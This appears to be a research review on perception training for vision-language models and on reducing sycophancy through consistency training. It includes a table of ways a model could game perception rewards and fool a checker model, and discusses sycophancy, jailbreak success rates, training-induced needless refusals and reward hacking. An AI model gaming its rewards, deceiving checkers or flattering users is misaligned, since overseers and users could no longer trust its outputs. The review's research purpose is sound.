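In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce a worked solution token by token. These solutions combined the true transcription with reasoning written by Qwen3-32B, a larger language model. Both small models started near zero in perception and reasoning. On Sudoku, fine-tuning raised the small Qwen model's reasoning score by 43.6 points and its perception score by 9.8. InternVL gained 44.8 points in reasoning and only 0.2 in perception.

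Wu and colleagues attribute this to the length of the two parts. Let $\mathcal L_p$ be the total loss over the transcription's tokens and $\mathcal L_r$ the total over the reasoning, and let $|p|$ and $|r|$ be the numbers of tokens. The usual loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SFT}}=\frac{\mathcal L_p+\mathcal L_r}{|p|+|r|},$$

which gives every token the same weight. The transcription made up only 2.2% of the tokens in graph colouring and 2.5% in Sudoku. When Qwen trained on graph colouring, perception contributed 1.3% of the loss and 8.5% of the size of the gradient.

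To test this explanation, the researchers averaged the loss within each part and set the balance themselves:

$$\mathcal L_\lambda=\lambda\,\frac{\mathcal L_p}{|p|}+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{\mathcal L_r}{|r|}.$$

Ordinary training is equivalent to setting $\lambda$ to the transcription's share of the tokens, which is about 0.022 for graph colouring. Even the smallest value Wu and colleagues tried, 0.1, therefore gives perception more than four times its usual weight.

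They also tried an existing method called NGDiff, which sets the balance automatically at each step. If $g_p$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the perception and reasoning losses, the weight on perception is

$$w_p=\frac{1/\lVert g_p\rVert}{1/\lVert g_p\rVert+1/\lVert g_r\rVert}.$$

If the reasoning gradient is four times as large as the perception gradient, perception gets a weight of 0.8 and reasoning 0.2, so both contribute equally to how the model's parameters change.

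| Puzzles solved from the picture (%) | Colouring, Qwen | Colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.8 | 10.6 | 6.4 | 0.8 |
| Best fixed $\lambda$ | 21.0 | 20.6 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| NGDiff | 25.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 | 19.0 |

NGDiff raised the end-to-end score by 10.0 to 18.2 points. The examples and their labels stayed the same, so the gain came entirely from how training weighted them. This is strong evidence that token imbalance held perception back in these tasks. But the imbalance was unusually severe, because the worked solutions came from a model that reasons at length. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which perception took up 17.6% of the tokens in vision-language models' ordinary answers, and 12% to 14% after reinforcement learning. Reweighting would probably help less with those answers.

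With the same number of training steps, putting more weight on perception (a larger $\lambda$) improved transcription but worsened reasoning. Solving a puzzle takes both, so the end-to-end score was highest at an intermediate $\lambda$. As a hypothetical example, a model that reads 10% of puzzles correctly and solves 60% of those will solve 6% overall. If it reads 40% correctly and solves 50% of those, it will solve 20% overall, but if it reads 70% correctly and solves 20% of those, it will solve only 14%. The trade-off also appeared when the researchers gave the models a separate round of perception training beforehand, so it was not just a result of starting with poor perception.

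### Reward coupling in reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues then applied GRPO, with a reward of 1 for each solved puzzle, to fine-tuned models whose perception and reasoning scores were about equal. Reasoning again improved more than perception for both models and both tasks.

Giving the transcription tokens more weight made the results worse, so token counts do not explain the result this time, even though the transcription's share of the tokens fell further, from 2.2% to 1.5% for Qwen on graph colouring. Qwen's perception score was 22.6% with standard GRPO, 15.4% with $\lambda=0.1$ and 2.2% with $\lambda=0.5$, and the end-to-end score fell too. In supervised fine-tuning, extra weight strengthens an accurate signal because every transcription token has a correct target, whereas in GRPO the transcription shares the final answer's advantage, so extra weight amplifies anything misleading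 in that signal.

The researchers' alternative explanation is reward coupling, meaning that the reward depends more closely on one skill than on the other. They sampled 2,500 answers for each combination of model and task and found that the reward's correlation was 0.34 to 0.43 with perception and 0.65 to 1.00 with reasoning. They argue that an accurate transcription earns a reward only if the reasoning also succeeds, while the reasoning determines the final answer more directly.

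This argument is incomplete, because good reasoning also goes unrewarded when the transcription is wrong. Suppose transcriptions are right with probability $u$ and reasoning with probability $v$, independently, and the reward requires both. The correlations are then

$$\rho_{\text{perception}}=\sqrt{\frac{v(1-u)}{1-uv}},\qquad \rho_{\text{reasoning}}=\sqrt{\frac{u(1-v)}{1-uv}}.$$

If transcription and reasoning are each right 50% of the time, both correlations are 0.58. If transcription is right 60% of the time and reasoning 30%, the correlations are 0.38 for transcription and 0.72 for reasoning. The reward therefore correlates more strongly with whichever skill succeeds less often, which may be either one.

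The starting models were about equally good at both skills, so the measured gap probably has another source. For this measurement, Wu and colleagues checked the reasoning against the model's own transcription, because the counterfactual test would have needed a second run. In Sudoku, a misread digit often leaves a grid with no solution, so a solution that fits the model's transcription usually fits the real grid too. The check on reasoning then becomes almost the same as the reward, which would explain a correlation as high as 1.00. The correlations therefore probably exaggerate the difference, and changing the reward is a better test.

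### Adding a reward for accurate transcription

The new reward combines perception accuracy $a_p$, which is 1 for a perfect transcription and 0 otherwise, with end-to-end accuracy $a$:

$$R_\alpha=\alpha\,a_p+(1-\alpha)\,a.$$

In the café example with eight sampled answers, setting $\alpha=0.5$ raises the advantage of an answer with the right price and a wrong sum from −0.58 to +0.30, so training now makes that accurate reading more probable instead of less. The average advantage of answers with the right price rises from 0.58 to 0.90, but the average for answers with a correct sum falls from 0.58 to 0.30. GRPO always rescales the rewards in a group to the same spread, so strengthening the signal about perception weakens the signal about reasoning. When every sum is wrong, the outcome reward provides no training signal, but the perception reward still does if some answers have the right price.

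| Puzzles solved from the picture (%) | Colouring, Qwen | Colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 15.8 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| Outcome reward only | 18.8 | 20.6 | 50.6 | 40.2 |
| With perception reward, best $\alpha$ | 22.4 | 22.6 | 56.6 | 38.6 |
| Difference | +3.6 | +2.0 | +6.0 | −1.6 |

These effects are much smaller than those of reweighting in supervised fine-tuning, and on Sudoku the outcome reward alone produced a far larger gain than adding the perception reward did. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because Wu and colleagues ran nearly every experiment only once. When they repeated one Sudoku setting five times, the results had a standard deviation of 2.0 points, at least as large as each of the two differences for InternVL. Those runs, apparently with Qwen, averaged 54.7%, which suggests a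 typical gain closer to 4 points than to 6. Choosing the best of several values of $\alpha$ also favours the new reward slightly.

The evidence for reward coupling is therefore weaker than the evidence for token imbalance. Both sets of evidence come from models with 2 billion parameters. A larger model that already reads these pictures reliably would gain less from either remedy, and one that reasons better might lose less in the trade-off, but the experiments did not test either possibility.

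### Rewards without a true transcription

Ordinary photographs and diagrams don't come with exact transcriptions, so developers need a substitute for $a_p$. Wu and colleagues compared three. The first, which takes the least compute, uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. The second, from a method called Vision-SR1, has the model answer the question again from its own transcription without seeing the picture, and rewards the transcription if the new answer is right. The third, inspired by the Perception-R1 method, compares the transcription with one by a stronger "teacher" model, here Gemini 3 Flash. The table shows how well each reward correlates with true perception accuracy.

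| Correlation with perception accuracy | Colouring, Qwen | Colouring, InternVL | Sudoku, Qwen | Sudoku, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | 0.348 | 0.407 | 0.419 | 0.425 |
| CLIP | −0.001 | −0.001 | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| One new answer without the picture | 0.320 | 0.373 | 0.466 | 0.457 |
| Average of four new answers | 0.658 | 0.671 | 0.713 | 0.698 |
| Teacher's transcription | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.749 | 0.720 |

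CLIP captures the general subject of a picture but can't detect whether a transcription misses one line of a graph. A single new answer is hardly better than the outcome reward because it also fails whenever the reasoning fails. Averaging four answers removes some of that noise but takes more computation.

The researchers trained Qwen on graph colouring with two of these substitutes. The teacher's reward brought the end-to-end score to 21.0%, compared with 18.8% for the outcome reward and 22.4% for the true perception reward. The reward from one new answer reached only 18.4%. The scores follow the same order as the correlations, although each again comes from a single run. Measuring the correlation on a small set of labelled pictures could help reject a poor reward before training with it.

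Wu and colleagues also tested their remedies on more realistic questions, training Qwen on the data released with Vision-SR1. NGDiff improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 3.3 points on HallusionBench, a test of visual illusions and false descriptions, and by 1.3 points on MMMU-Pro, which has college-level questions. It made no difference on MathVerse's picture-heavy math problems. For the perception reward, a 30-billion-parameter model judged whether each description was accurate and sufficient for the question. The reward added 1.3 points on MathVerse, 0.9 on MMMU-Pro and nothing on HallusionBench. These tests do not score perception separately, so the small gains could come from better perception or better reasoning.

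### PAPO: comparing intact and masked pictures

Developers can also encourage a model to use the picture without checking any description of it. In *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) first examined how often a model's errors come from perception. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on about 39,000 visual questions, then sorted 200 of its wrong answers from four benchmarks by hand. In 67% of them, the main fault was misreading the picture, such as assigning a length to the wrong side of a triangle. The rest were faults in reasoning or arithmetic, or final answers that contradicted the steps before them.

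Their method, PAPO, compares how probable an answer is with and without most of the picture. The model first answers a question $q$ about a picture $I$. The program then covers a random 60% of the picture's patches and computes how probable the same answer $o$ would have been:

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I)}{\pi_\theta(o\mid q,I_{\text{mask}})}.$$

A ratio near 1 means that the model would have written much the same thing without seeing most of the picture. PAPO adds a term to the GRPO objective that rewards a difference between the two:

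$$\mathcal J_{\text{PAPO}}=\mathcal J_{\text{GRPO}}+\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}\big]-\eta_1 H[\pi_\theta]-\eta_2 H[\pi_\theta^{\text{mask}}].$$

Unlike GRPO's usual KL penalty, this KL term has a positive sign, so it pushes the two sets of probabilities apart. $H$ measures how uncertain the model is about its next words, and $\gamma$, $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are weights. The method needs no descriptions, annotations or second model.

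PAPO raised the average score on nine tests from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one. About three fifths of the larger model's gain came from one counting test, on which its accuracy rose from 73.9% to 89.8%. The paper's largest improvement in this average, a relative gain of 17.5%, is over a version of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, whose training had collapsed. When Wang and colleagues stabilised that version, it scored 62.3% and PAPO scored 63.2%.

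Among the hand-sorted errors, PAPO made 30.5% fewer perception errors than GRPO, which suggests that perception did improve. The researchers also followed 60 questions on which the GRPO model had misread the picture. PAPO answered 41% of them correctly, misread 24% again and failed in some other way on 25%, with the remaining tenth unaccounted for. Some of these corrections would have happened anyway, because the researchers had picked questions that GRPO got wrong, and a model that samples its words will sometimes succeed on a second attempt. The questions that PAPO misread again or failed in some other way show why fewer misreadings don't translate directly into more correct answers.

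PAPO can also cause the model it trains to collapse. Its code estimates the KL term as $\rho-\log\rho-1$, which has no upper limit. An answer that is ten times as probable with the full picture scores 6.7, and one that is a hundred times as probable scores 94.4. A model can therefore earn a high reward by writing text whose probability changes greatly when the picture does, whether or not the text is accurate. Roughly this happened when the weight $\gamma$ was too high, and the collapsed models filled their reasoning with irrelevant words and numbers. With $\gamma=0.04$, the smaller model's average fell to 34.4%, well below ordinary GRPO. Larger models collapsed at lower weights, and covering the whole picture made collapse faster.

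The two terms in $H$ penalise the model's uncertainty with the intact and the masked picture. Both uncertainties rose as a model collapsed, and penalising them prevented the collapse in most settings but did not help when $\gamma$ was 0.04.

The reward also applies to every word of every answer. Rezaei and colleagues object that it therefore reinforces misreadings, because a wrong statement about a picture can depend on the picture as much as a correct one. In their tests, which used the same training data but partly different benchmarks, PAPO hardly improved on GRPO. PAPO averaged 38.1% and GRPO 37.8% with the smaller model, and 46.8% and 46.7% with the larger.

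### Giving credit to particular words

Rezaei and colleagues' CPPO tries to fix this by choosing which words to train. It hides most of the picture and measures how much less certain the model becomes about each word of its answer. This helps distinguish words that depend on the picture, such as "the base is 10 cm", from the steps for solving an equation. CPPO then selects the half of the words whose uncertainty rises most, but only in answers that scored above their group's average.

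For each of these words, it compares the effects of two altered pictures. One has a slight change in colour or angle that leaves the content visible, and the other has most of the content removed. If $D^+$ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the original picture and for the slightly changed one, and $D^-$ is the same quantity for the picture with content removed, the loss is

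$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{D^--D^+}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ sets the scale. The loss falls as the missing content matters more to the model than the harmless change. It approaches zero once the gap is large, so unlike PAPO's term it offers almost nothing for pushing the predictions further apart.

CPPO reached averages of 40.0% and 48.2% in the same comparison. Training took 39% longer than with GRPO, but the extra computation does not explain the gain, because GRPO with twice as much training averaged 39.5% on four of the benchmarks, compared with 40.5% for CPPO. The choice of words to apply the loss to also mattered. In a smaller experiment, applying it to every word gave an average of 36.2%, compared with 38.6% when it was applied to half of them.

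A separate checking model can give more precise criticism. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained one called Perceval on examples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had annotated. Perceval compares each claim about the picture with the picture itself and returns the exact phrases that are wrong. If $m_t$ is 1 for a token in such a phrase and 0 elsewhere, the token's advantage becomes

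$$A'_t=A-\alpha\,m_t\,|A|.$$

The best setting was $\alpha=0.1$. In the café example, this lowers the advantage of a misread price from −0.58 to −0.64. An accurate price followed by a wrong sum stays at −0.58, because Perceval only adds penalties. If all the answers to a question are wrong, every $A$ is zero and so is the penalty, even if Perceval has detected the misreadings. A reward like that of Wu and colleagues would still distinguish between these answers.

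Compared with GRPO, Perceval raised accuracy on V*, a test of finding small objects in detailed pictures, from 80.1% to 83.3% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 84.3% to 86.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model. V* has only 191 pictures, so these gains amount to six and four pictures. Results on other tests were mostly positive. Both models gained about 3 points on a mathematics test, although Perceval had intervened only on perception questions during training. With $\alpha=0.3$, accuracy on V* fell below that of GRPO. Min and colleagues suggest that the penalty applied to too many harmless words, since Perceval marks whole phrases.

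Perceval can also help after training. When it finds a false claim, the program cuts the answer off just before that claim and lets the model continue from there. With up to 16 attempts, this raised the smaller model's accuracy on V* to 89.5%, compared with 85.9% for a majority vote over 16 answers.

### How models could game these rewards

All of these designs reward something that accompanies good perception, and a model can sometimes produce it without perceiving better.

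| Method | What it rewards or penalises | Who or what judges | How a model could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-SR1 | A separate description from which the model can answer without the picture | The same model | Put the final answer in the description |
| Perception-R1 | Visual facts stated during reasoning | A language model with annotated solutions | State the expected facts but ignore them in the answer |
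| Perceval | False claims about the picture | A model trained to find them | Make fewer or vaguer claims, or errors the checker misses |
| PAPO | A large effect of masking on the answer's probability | The model's own probabilities | Write text that changes erratically with the picture |
| CPPO | Words that depend on the picture's content, in successful answers | The model's own probabilities | Depend on the wrong detail and reach the right answer by luck |

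Wang and colleagues observed the problem with PAPO in training, and Rezaei and colleagues describe the one with Vision-SR1. The other problems listed follow from how the rewards work and may be rare in practice. For instance, CPPO's restriction to successful answers should exclude most misreadings if the questions are hard to answer by guessing.

Min and colleagues checked whether the model was gaming Perceval by tracking how often Perceval found a false claim during training. The rate fell and then levelled off. They interpret this as genuine improvement, because the rate should have kept falling if the model were learning to deceive Perceval. This is weak evidence, because Perceval both determines the penalty and measures whether the penalty worked. A model that had learned to avoid the errors Perceval can detect, while still making others, could produce the same curve. Human checks of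 a sample of answers from the start and end of training would be more informative.

A perception reward may hurt performance even when the model doesn't exploit it. Rezaei and colleagues argue that forcing a model to finish its description before it starts reasoning disrupts its usual process, which may involve returning to the picture several times. In their comparison, the 7-billion-parameter Vision-SR1 model averaged 43.9%, lower than GRPO's 46.7%, while Perception-R1 averaged 47.3%. These models had different training data, so the differences may not come from the rewards.

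### Which layers reinforcement learning changes

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) examined three families of vision-language models whose developers had released versions from before fine-tuning, after supervised fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning. Average benchmark scores rose at each stage in all three families, but separate measures of perception and reasoning did not.

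Their measure of perception counts a question only if the model answers it correctly with the picture and incorrectly when the picture is replaced with a black image. This excludes questions the model can answer from the text, but it also means the score can fall while perception stays the same. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly with the picture, and still answers 20 of those correctly with a black image, it scores 40%. If training teaches it to guess another 10 of the 60 from the text, the score drops to 30%. The uneven results therefore show that higher benchmark scores are not good evidence of better perception, but they don't show that training damaged perception.

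To see where a model processes pictures, Li and colleagues made pairs of pictures that differed in one detail, such as a printed word. They replaced one picture's activations at a single layer with the other's and checked whether the answer changed. Recognising objects depended mainly on the first third of the layers, while reading text, counting and locating objects also depended on the middle third. To see where the model reasons, they skipped one layer at a time while it solved written mathematics problems. Skipping layers in the last third hurt performance most.

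Reinforcement learning consistently changed the middle and late layers. It increased attention from the words of the model's reasoning to the picture in those layers, while attention in the early layers barely changed. It also concentrated the weight changes there in fewer directions than supervised fine-tuning did.

To test whether these changes matter, Li and colleagues put the middle and late layers of a model trained with reinforcement learning into its supervised predecessor. This improved the predecessor's reasoning and its use of visual information in reasoning. When they froze the middle or late layers during reinforcement learning, most of the benefit of reinforcement learning disappeared. Freezing the early layers did much less harm. These interventions are better evidence than the attention patterns, since a model can attend more to a picture without using it better.

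The results fit the evidence from probes that language models often receive a visual detail but fail to use it. Rewarding final answers seems mainly to improve how the later layers use the information extracted by earlier ones. If so, it would repair readout failures more readily than misperceptions. However, the comparison covers models trained on final answers, so it doesn't show whether a perception reward would change the early layers more.

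### A written account is not the representation

The methods that judge descriptions or individual claims score what a model writes about a picture, which can differ from what its activations represent. A model can answer correctly after a faulty description. When Wu and colleagues gave transcription tokens a weight of 0.5 in reinforcement learning, Qwen transcribed 2.2% of the graphs correctly but coloured 13.2% correctly, so at least 11% of the graphs had a wrong transcription and a correct solution. Some of these solutions may have been lucky, since missing a line doesn't affect the solution if its two ends happen to get different colours. The model could also still attend to the picture while it reasoned, and may have used details it had not written down.

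The activations can also hold more detail than the answer, as when they distinguish the slant of a surface almost continuously but the model reports a round number. Someone who sorts errors by reading the answers would call this a perception error, so the 67% that Wang and colleagues found may include many readout failures. A perception reward might help here, because it trains the model to put into words what it already represents.

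PAPO and CPPO do not rely on a description, but they measure only how much the output depends on the picture. A model that consistently confuses two similar symbols depends on the picture as much as one that tells them apart.

Probes could separate these possibilities in the graph-colouring task. Researchers would train a probe to detect whether a line joins two given points, using the activations the language model receives from the picture, and would fit it both before and after training the model with the perception reward. If the model's transcriptions improved while the probe's accuracy stayed the same, the reward would mostly have taught the model to report what it had already encoded. If the probe's accuracy improved as well, the reward would have changed the encoding.

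## Sycophancy: training on outputs compared with training on activations

The perception rewards for visual puzzles all use text or its probabilities, so they don't show how training on activations would compare. Researchers have directly compared training on outputs with training on activations in the case of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when that opinion is wrong.

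Suppose a user asks whether the capital of Australia is (A) Sydney or (B) Canberra, and the model answers B. Another user asks the same question but adds "I think it's A, but what would you say?", and the model answers A. Researchers call the first prompt the clean prompt and the second the wrapped prompt. The model evidently knows the answer, since it gets the clean prompt right. The user's opinion may have kept the model from retrieving the answer, or the model may have retrieved it and gone along with the user anyway.

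### False claims that a model could have corrected

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, studied a closely related fault, in which the pressure comes from a task rather than the user's opinion. They gave eight models 300 false claims, both alone and inside routine requests such as help with a thesis. Every model corrected at least 80% of the claims when they stood alone. Inside requests, the models left between 19.3% (Qwen3.5-Plus) and 89.6% (GPT-5.1) of the same claims uncorrected. The requests discouraged unsolicited comments, so a model that didn't correct a claim was partly following instructions.

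To locate the fault, the researchers took 134 false claims that Qwen3.5-9B corrected when they stood alone but not when they were part of a request. Over the words of the claim, activations in the two conditions had a cosine similarity above 0.99 at every layer, and the model assigned the words similar probabilities. The conditions differed at the last position of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. Activations there overlapped in layers 3 to 7 and were furthest apart in layers 11 to 23. Inside a request, the claim received only about 0.6 times as much attention in the early layers as when it stood alone, but at least twice as much in the late layers, when the model was already on course to comply.

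Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error but does not act on it. The matching activations alone don't prove this, because a model that missed the error both times would also encode the claim the same way twice. But this model corrected the claims when they stood alone, so a nearly identical encoding probably contains the information needed to correct them.

The steering results support this reading. The researchers averaged the difference between the last-position activations in the two conditions and added that direction at layer 11 while the model wrote. Qwen then corrected 58.2% of the 134 claims, compared with none without steering and 20.5% when the prompt told it to check facts. In a separate test, the learned direction produced corrections in 50% of cases and a random direction in 10%. Steering also lowered Qwen's accuracy on a 233-question sample of MMLU-Pro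 from 77.6% to 61.0%. On Llama 3.1 8B, it raised corrections from 39.6% to 53.7% without lowering the MMLU-Pro score. With a gentler method, which strengthens the model's representation of the claim at the final layer, Qwen corrected 32.8% of the claims and its MMLU-Pro score did not fall. Every test prompt contained a false claim, so the tests didn't measure whether these methods also make a model object to true ones.

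### Matching the answer or matching the activations

Unlike steering, consistency training changes a model's weights. It trains the model to respond to a wrapped prompt as it responds to the clean one. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) compares a version that works on outputs with one that works on activations. In both, the model supplies its own targets, so nobody has to write example answers.

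The output version, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work by Chua and colleagues. The model first answers the clean prompt with its initial weights $\theta_0$. Training then makes that answer, $y$, more probable after the wrapped prompt:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BCT}}=-\sum_t\log\pi_\theta\big(y_t\mid x_{\text{wrapped}},\,y_{<t}\big),\qquad y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x_{\text{clean}}).$$

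Here $y_t$ is token $t$ of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In the example, the model's own answer "B" becomes the target for the prompt in which the user prefers A.

Activation consistency training (ACT), which Irpan and colleagues introduced, compares the model's internal state on the two prompts before it starts to answer:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{ACT}}=\mathbb E_{t,\ell}\Big[\big\lVert h_{\theta,t,\ell}(x_{\text{wrapped}})-h_{\theta_0,t,\ell}(x_{\text{clean}})\big\rVert^2\Big].$$

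Here $h_{\theta,t,\ell}$ is the residual stream at position $t$ and layer $\ell$. Each layer adds its results to this running vector. The average covers all layers, but only the positions at the end where the two prompts have the same words, because matching more positions made the model behave erratically. The clean activations come from the initial model and stay fixed, and the loss does not include any answer.

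Before training anything, the researchers checked whether matching activations could reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. The share of questions on which it avoided the user's wrong answer rose from 49% to 86%. That is close to the maximum, because the model gets 61% of these questions right when the prompt contains no user opinion, and if its errors fall evenly on the three wrong options, it will pick the suggested one about 13% of the time. Replacing the activations at a single middle layer raised the share only to 65%.

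They then trained four Gemma models and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its reasoning mode off, on questions from three public datasets and tested them on MMLU. They tuned the learning rate separately for each method. For comparison, they trained with DPO, using the model's answer to the clean prompt as the preferred response and its answer to the wrapped prompt as the rejected one.

| User's wrong answer avoided (%) | Before training | DPO | BCT | ACT |
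|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 72.0 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 71.9 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 66.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 72.5 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 73.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

BCT and ACT each gained about 10 points on average. On Gemini, the strongest of the five models, BCT clearly helped, but ACT's gain was within the margin of error. Gemini's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions fell from 90.3% to 87.8% after ACT and to 89.1% after BCT. DPO had the best result on the smallest model but made Gemini much more sycophantic, so the success of one output-level method doesn't mean another will work.

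BCT and ACT achieved similar scores by changing the model in different ways. On Gemma 3 4B, BCT moved the activations on wrapped prompts further from those on clean prompts, while ACT brought them closer but hardly lowered BCT's loss. A model can therefore learn to ignore an opinion without processing wrapped and clean prompts alike. In another test, on Gemma 2 2B, ACT did worse when it could change only the later half of the layers (60.0% instead of 64.0%), which suggests that the opinion takes effect partly in the earlier half.

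### Resistance to jailbreaks

Irpan and colleagues also compared the methods on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model fulfil a request it would normally refuse. They trained only on requests that the model refused without the jailbreak. The table averages two tests of jailbreak resistance and two tests of needless refusals, which use harmless requests that look harmful.

| | Jailbreaks that succeed (%): before | BCT | ACT | Harmless requests answered (%): before | BCT | ACT |
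|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 46.8 | 9.5 | 19.4 | 82.5 | 79.8 | 81.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57.9 | 10.5 | 19.1 | 83.9 | 81.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.1 | 27.0 | 57.8 | 93.8 | 89.2 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.0 | 14.7 | 47.5 | 95.1 | 91.2 | 97.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.5 | 5.7 | 38.1 | 93.8 | 75.5 | 88.3 |

BCT gave every model much stronger protection but also caused more needless refusals, especially on Gemini. Some of these extra refusals come from the choice of training settings, since milder settings led to fewer refusals but also less protection. ACT hardly affected the Gemma models' answers to harmless requests. With ACT, Gemini's answer rate fell by 5.5 points, but this could be chance because the two tests contain only 191 requests in total. Combining both methods on Gemini gave almost the same result as BCT alone.

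One likely reason for BCT's advantage is that it trains every word of the refusal, whereas ACT trains only on the prompt. The ending shared by both versions of the prompt can also be very short.

Irpan and colleagues expected ACT either to be too difficult to train or to clearly outperform BCT, because its loss constrains the model's computation more directly. They report that this expectation was wrong.

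### A later comparison in which ACT wins

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, repeated the comparison on five open models and added two methods of their own. One matches the activations inside the multilayer perceptrons, and the other matches how each attention head distributes its attention. Their main measure is the biased reasoning rate,

$$\text{BRR}=P(\text{suggested answer}\mid x_{\text{wrapped}})-P(\text{suggested answer}\mid x_{\text{clean}}),$$

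which subtracts the cases in which the model would have chosen the suggested answer anyway. The first two columns of results show what fraction of the original BRR remained after training, so 0 is ideal. The last column is the share of sycophantic answers on a test from Anthropic, where 0.50 means no sycophancy.

| Average of five models | BRR remaining, held-out prompts | BRR remaining, MMLU | Anthropic test |
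|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| BCT | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| ACT | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.80 |
| Matching perceptron activations | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Matching attention | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.84 |

ACT removed nearly all of the measured bias on multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer, while BCT removed very little. The two look equal on Anthropic's test only because BCT lowered the rate for Gemma 3 27B from 91.7% to 46.2%. On the other four models, the average rate was 87.5% after BCT and 79.4% after ACT. Both are still far from 50%, so ACT's success on the multiple-choice questions did not carry over well to Anthropic's test.

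The disagreement with Irpan and colleagues cannot be due to different models, because both papers include Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 27B. The choice of metric does not explain it either. The earlier paper's scores can be converted to BRR by assuming that a model's errors on clean prompts fall evenly on the three wrong options. On that estimate, BCT and ACT each removed 42% to 45% of the bias in both models. In the later paper, ACT removed practically all of the bias, while BCT removed none from the 4B model and 8% from the 27B model.

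The layers are also an unlikely cause, because both teams applied ACT's loss at every layer. Both also changed only attention weights, although Gautam and colleagues did so with LoRA. The prompts probably differed, because before training the opinion had about twice as much effect on Gemma 3 4B in the later paper. The positions may have differed too. For their own two methods, Gautam and colleagues matched activations across all the text the prompts share, not just the ending. If they did the same for ACT, it would have been trained on more positions.

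The most plausible explanation for BCT's poor result is too little training. BCT also failed to protect Gemma 3 27B in the later paper's jailbreak experiments, where the rate at which jailbreaks succeeded on the ClearHarm test went from 49% to 51%. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to reduce that rate from 76% to 11% on the same model and test. When Gautam and colleagues tested variants of their own methods on sycophancy, they used a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$. In a separate experiment on keeping a model from adopting another identity, they used a peak rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, about 67 times higher, and BCT worked perfectly. If the BCT runs on sycophancy used the lower rate, the model may have barely changed.

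ACT may have been undertrained in the earlier paper, where it reached 64.0% on Gemma 2 2B, although replacing the activations had reached 86%. Both methods can reduce sycophancy, but the two papers do not establish which is better. That would require comparing the methods on the same prompts, with the training tuned for each. The later paper doesn't establish this for jailbreaks either. Its summary lists the same success rates for ACT as for BCT, but Gautam and colleagues also state that they did not test ACT on jailbreaks.

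The activation methods clearly fail in one case. Some Gemma models write increasingly distressed replies when a user repeatedly rejects their answers. BCT, with calm replies as targets, almost eliminated this pattern over 20 turns, but all three activation methods made it worse. The pattern develops over a whole conversation, so there may be no shared part of the prompt where the clean activations would correct it.

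To study how the methods change the model, Gautam and colleagues also took the questions on which the original Gemma 3 4B had followed the user and the ACT-trained version had not. When they replaced the original model's residual stream at layer 26 with the trained model's, the original model answered 78% of these questions correctly. The three activation methods shifted activations in similar directions, while BCT shifted them in a different one. However, BCT had not reduced this model's sycophancy on MMLU, so its direction may not be typical of successful output training.

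### Consistency with a faulty answer

Both methods assume that the model behaves well on the clean prompt. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) examined what happens when it doesn't. They gave open models various faults and then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including BCT and ACT. They made models sycophantic by fine-tuning them on greatest common divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. After this fine-tuning, the models also confirmed wrong answers.

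| Average change in the fault (percentage points) | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |

Each figure is an average of 20 runs. ACT increased sycophancy in nearly all of them. BCT's effect was less consistent. Sycophancy fell in 35% of its runs, so the average increase could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani attribute the difference from Irpan and colleagues' results to the starting models. Consistency training makes a model's behaviour on wrapped prompts more like its behaviour on clean ones. If a model shows a fault in 40% of its answers to wrapped prompts and 5% of its answers to clean ones, training should lower the 40%, but if the clean rate is 60%, the same training raises it. This explanation does not fit the sycophancy experiment perfectly, because the paper's example of a clean prompt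 asks for a greatest common divisor and contains no opinion to agree with. The models may have learned to confirm things out of habit, or training may have had some other effect.

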